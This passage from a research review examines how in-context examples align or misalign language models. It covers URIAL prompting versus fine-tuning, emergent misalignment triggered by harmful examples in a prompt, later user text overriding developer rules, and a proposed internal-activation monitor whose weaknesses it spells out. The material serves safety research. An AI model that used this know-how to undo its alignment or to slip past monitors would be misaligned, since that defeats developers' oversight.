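With random examples from a high-quality set, first-answer scores rose until the prompt had 10 to 30 examples, then levelled off. Choosing examples by their effect on the score was more efficient. Adding one example chosen this way to URIAL raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and adding two more raised it to 7.81, still below the fine-tuned version's 8.27.

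Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on the same examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods were about equal up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. Additional examples therefore still contained something to learn after they had stopped helping the prompted model. This is consistent with a limit on a prompt's total influence, but the plateau could have other causes, such as the model having trouble using long prompts.

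### Whether the effect lasts through a conversation

The low scores on follow-up questions seem consistent with recency bias, because the user's first question and the model's answer now come between the examples and the new question. In Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL's advantage over no prompt shrank from 0.70 points on the first answer to 0.14 on the second.

Two other results point to a different cause. As Zhao and colleagues added more single-question examples, the follow-up scores fell below the base model's. If the examples were only losing their influence, the scores should have drifted back to the base model's level, so the examples were evidently still affecting the answers, but for the worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model copies the style of a single exchange and fails to adapt to a longer conversation.

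Adding a follow-up question and answer to each of the three URIAL examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Mistral-7B-v0.2 improved only from 5.55 to 5.68, so the format of the examples may not be the whole explanation for that model.

MT-Bench conversations have only two questions, and the benchmark doesn't test safety or include users who try to change the model's behaviour. Lin and colleagues illustrated longer conversations only with a case study. Neither study therefore tests the second half of Kossen and colleagues' argument, that later input can override alignment by example. This claim is still an inference from the labelling experiments.

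### Bad examples that spread

If a few good examples can improve a model's answers in general, a few bad ones might make them worse. Zhao and colleagues tested a harmless version of this by pairing each question in the prompt with the answer to a different one. With six mismatched examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13 on the first question, compared with 7.81 with the correct pairs and 6.25 with no examples. With three answers and no questions, it scored 6.83, almost as high as with three complete examples. So the style of the answers provided most of the benefit, but the model also imitated the mismatched pairs when the prompt contained them. This differs from what Min and colleagues found with random labels in 2022.

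A more serious version is emergent misalignment, in which bad examples from one narrow area lead to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models. The preprint *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues (2026) showing that narrow examples in a prompt can also cause it, and tests when this happens. The tests used different samples of harmful content, questions that hadn't appeared in the examples, and several prompt templates. Broad misalignment rose when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. The effect also depended on the content, the model, and who the messages appeared to come from.

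The weight of an example can therefore depend on what the rest of the prompt implies about its purpose, as well as on its content and position. URIAL also relies on continuation, because a base model answers by continuing the pattern of questions and answers. Examples may align or misalign a model through the same tendency to continue a pattern, though this is an inference, since no experiment here compares the two directly.

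Findings about fine-tuning may not apply to prompts. In the preprint *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on data such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They then used GPT-5.4 to rate the harmfulness of the models' answers to 822 general questions. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data, as measured by the base model's internal vectors. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

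This resembles kernel regression, where an example counts most for queries similar to it. The correlation is somewhat inflated, since Li and colleagues grouped questions with similar distances and reported the layer where the relationship was strongest. When they instead used prompts to make a model adopt a harmful persona, they found no relationship with distance. Those prompts weren't sets of narrow examples, so it is still unclear whether bad examples in a prompt mainly affect similar questions or affect all questions equally.

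### Consequences for evaluations and audits

A few-shot score from a single order of the examples depends partly on that order. In *Order Matters*, the standard deviation across orders averaged about 2 percentage points. If two equally good models are each tested in one random order, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging each model's score over ten orders reduces this standard deviation to about 0.9 points. Using the same order for both models doesn't solve the problem, because an order that suits one model may not suit the other.

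Evaluations, especially safety tests, should report the spread of results across example orders as well as the average. Suppose a model gives unwanted answers 20% of the time with one order of its examples and never with nine others. The average rate is 2%, but a developer who deploys the bad order will get a rate of 20%. Reporting the worst order would reveal this. The evaluation should also vary the examples themselves.

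Audits have a related weakness when a model judges records or answers by following labelled examples. If a single wrong example misleads the judge, as it misled the models Jiao and colleagues studied, it could distort many verdicts in the same direction. Averaging more such verdicts wouldn't remove the error. This extrapolates from small models solving puzzles, and it applies more to a judge that has to learn a company's own rules from the prompt than to one applying a familiar criterion.

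One check that takes little compute is to repeat part of the audit, leaving out a different example each time. With eight examples, that takes eight more runs. If leaving out one example changes many verdicts, someone should check its label.

### Watching for influence inside the model

Gao and Gao suggest that researchers could measure, and perhaps adjust, the internal signals that help determine whether a model follows its demonstrations. The best candidate is the gate that responds to repeated labels. In all four sizes of Qwen3, the gate's direction perfectly separated prompts with repeated labels from those without them in new pairs. Removing this direction when the prompt had repeated labels lowered the margin by 0.69 to 1.35 nats, so it affects the answer.

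A monitor would need much stronger evidence than this. At three of the four sizes, the perfect result comes from 23 pairs, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. The base model's direction also gave a positive signal on all 144 test prompts in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, but because the signal was always positive, this result doesn't show that the direction can distinguish one kind of prompt from another.

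The gate also registers whether labels repeat, not whether the examples are good or bad, or whether the model will follow them in its answer. Examples of written behaviour often contain no repeated label. A useful monitor, which is so far only a proposal, would probably have to combine several signals, and developers would have to test it on ordinary conversations, where false alarms matter most. If it worked, they could respond to its alarms by warning the user or by using activation steering to shift the model back.

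### When later text should count more

Recency bias is sometimes useful. If a user asks for answers in French and later asks for English, the model should switch to English, even after twenty answers in French. A model that gave every message equal weight would be slow to accept corrections, including corrections of its own mistakes and unsafe behaviour.

Developers usually want later instructions to replace earlier ones from the same source, but they don't want a user's text to cancel their rules just because it comes later. A model that weights instructions by position alone can't do both. Training could teach a model to rank instructions by source, for example by rewarding it for following the developer's rules when a user's later examples contradict them, and for following the user's later request when it breaks no rule.

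Such training may well change the balance that Kossen and colleagues measured, since their prompts contained only labelled texts with no difference in authority. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* found that the apparent source of a message matters, which suggests that models already use some information about authority. A direct test would place the same examples in the developer's instructions and in the user's messages, then count how many later examples are needed to reverse the model's behaviour, both before and after the training. If the training worked, that number should rise when users contradict the developer and stay low when users update their own requests.
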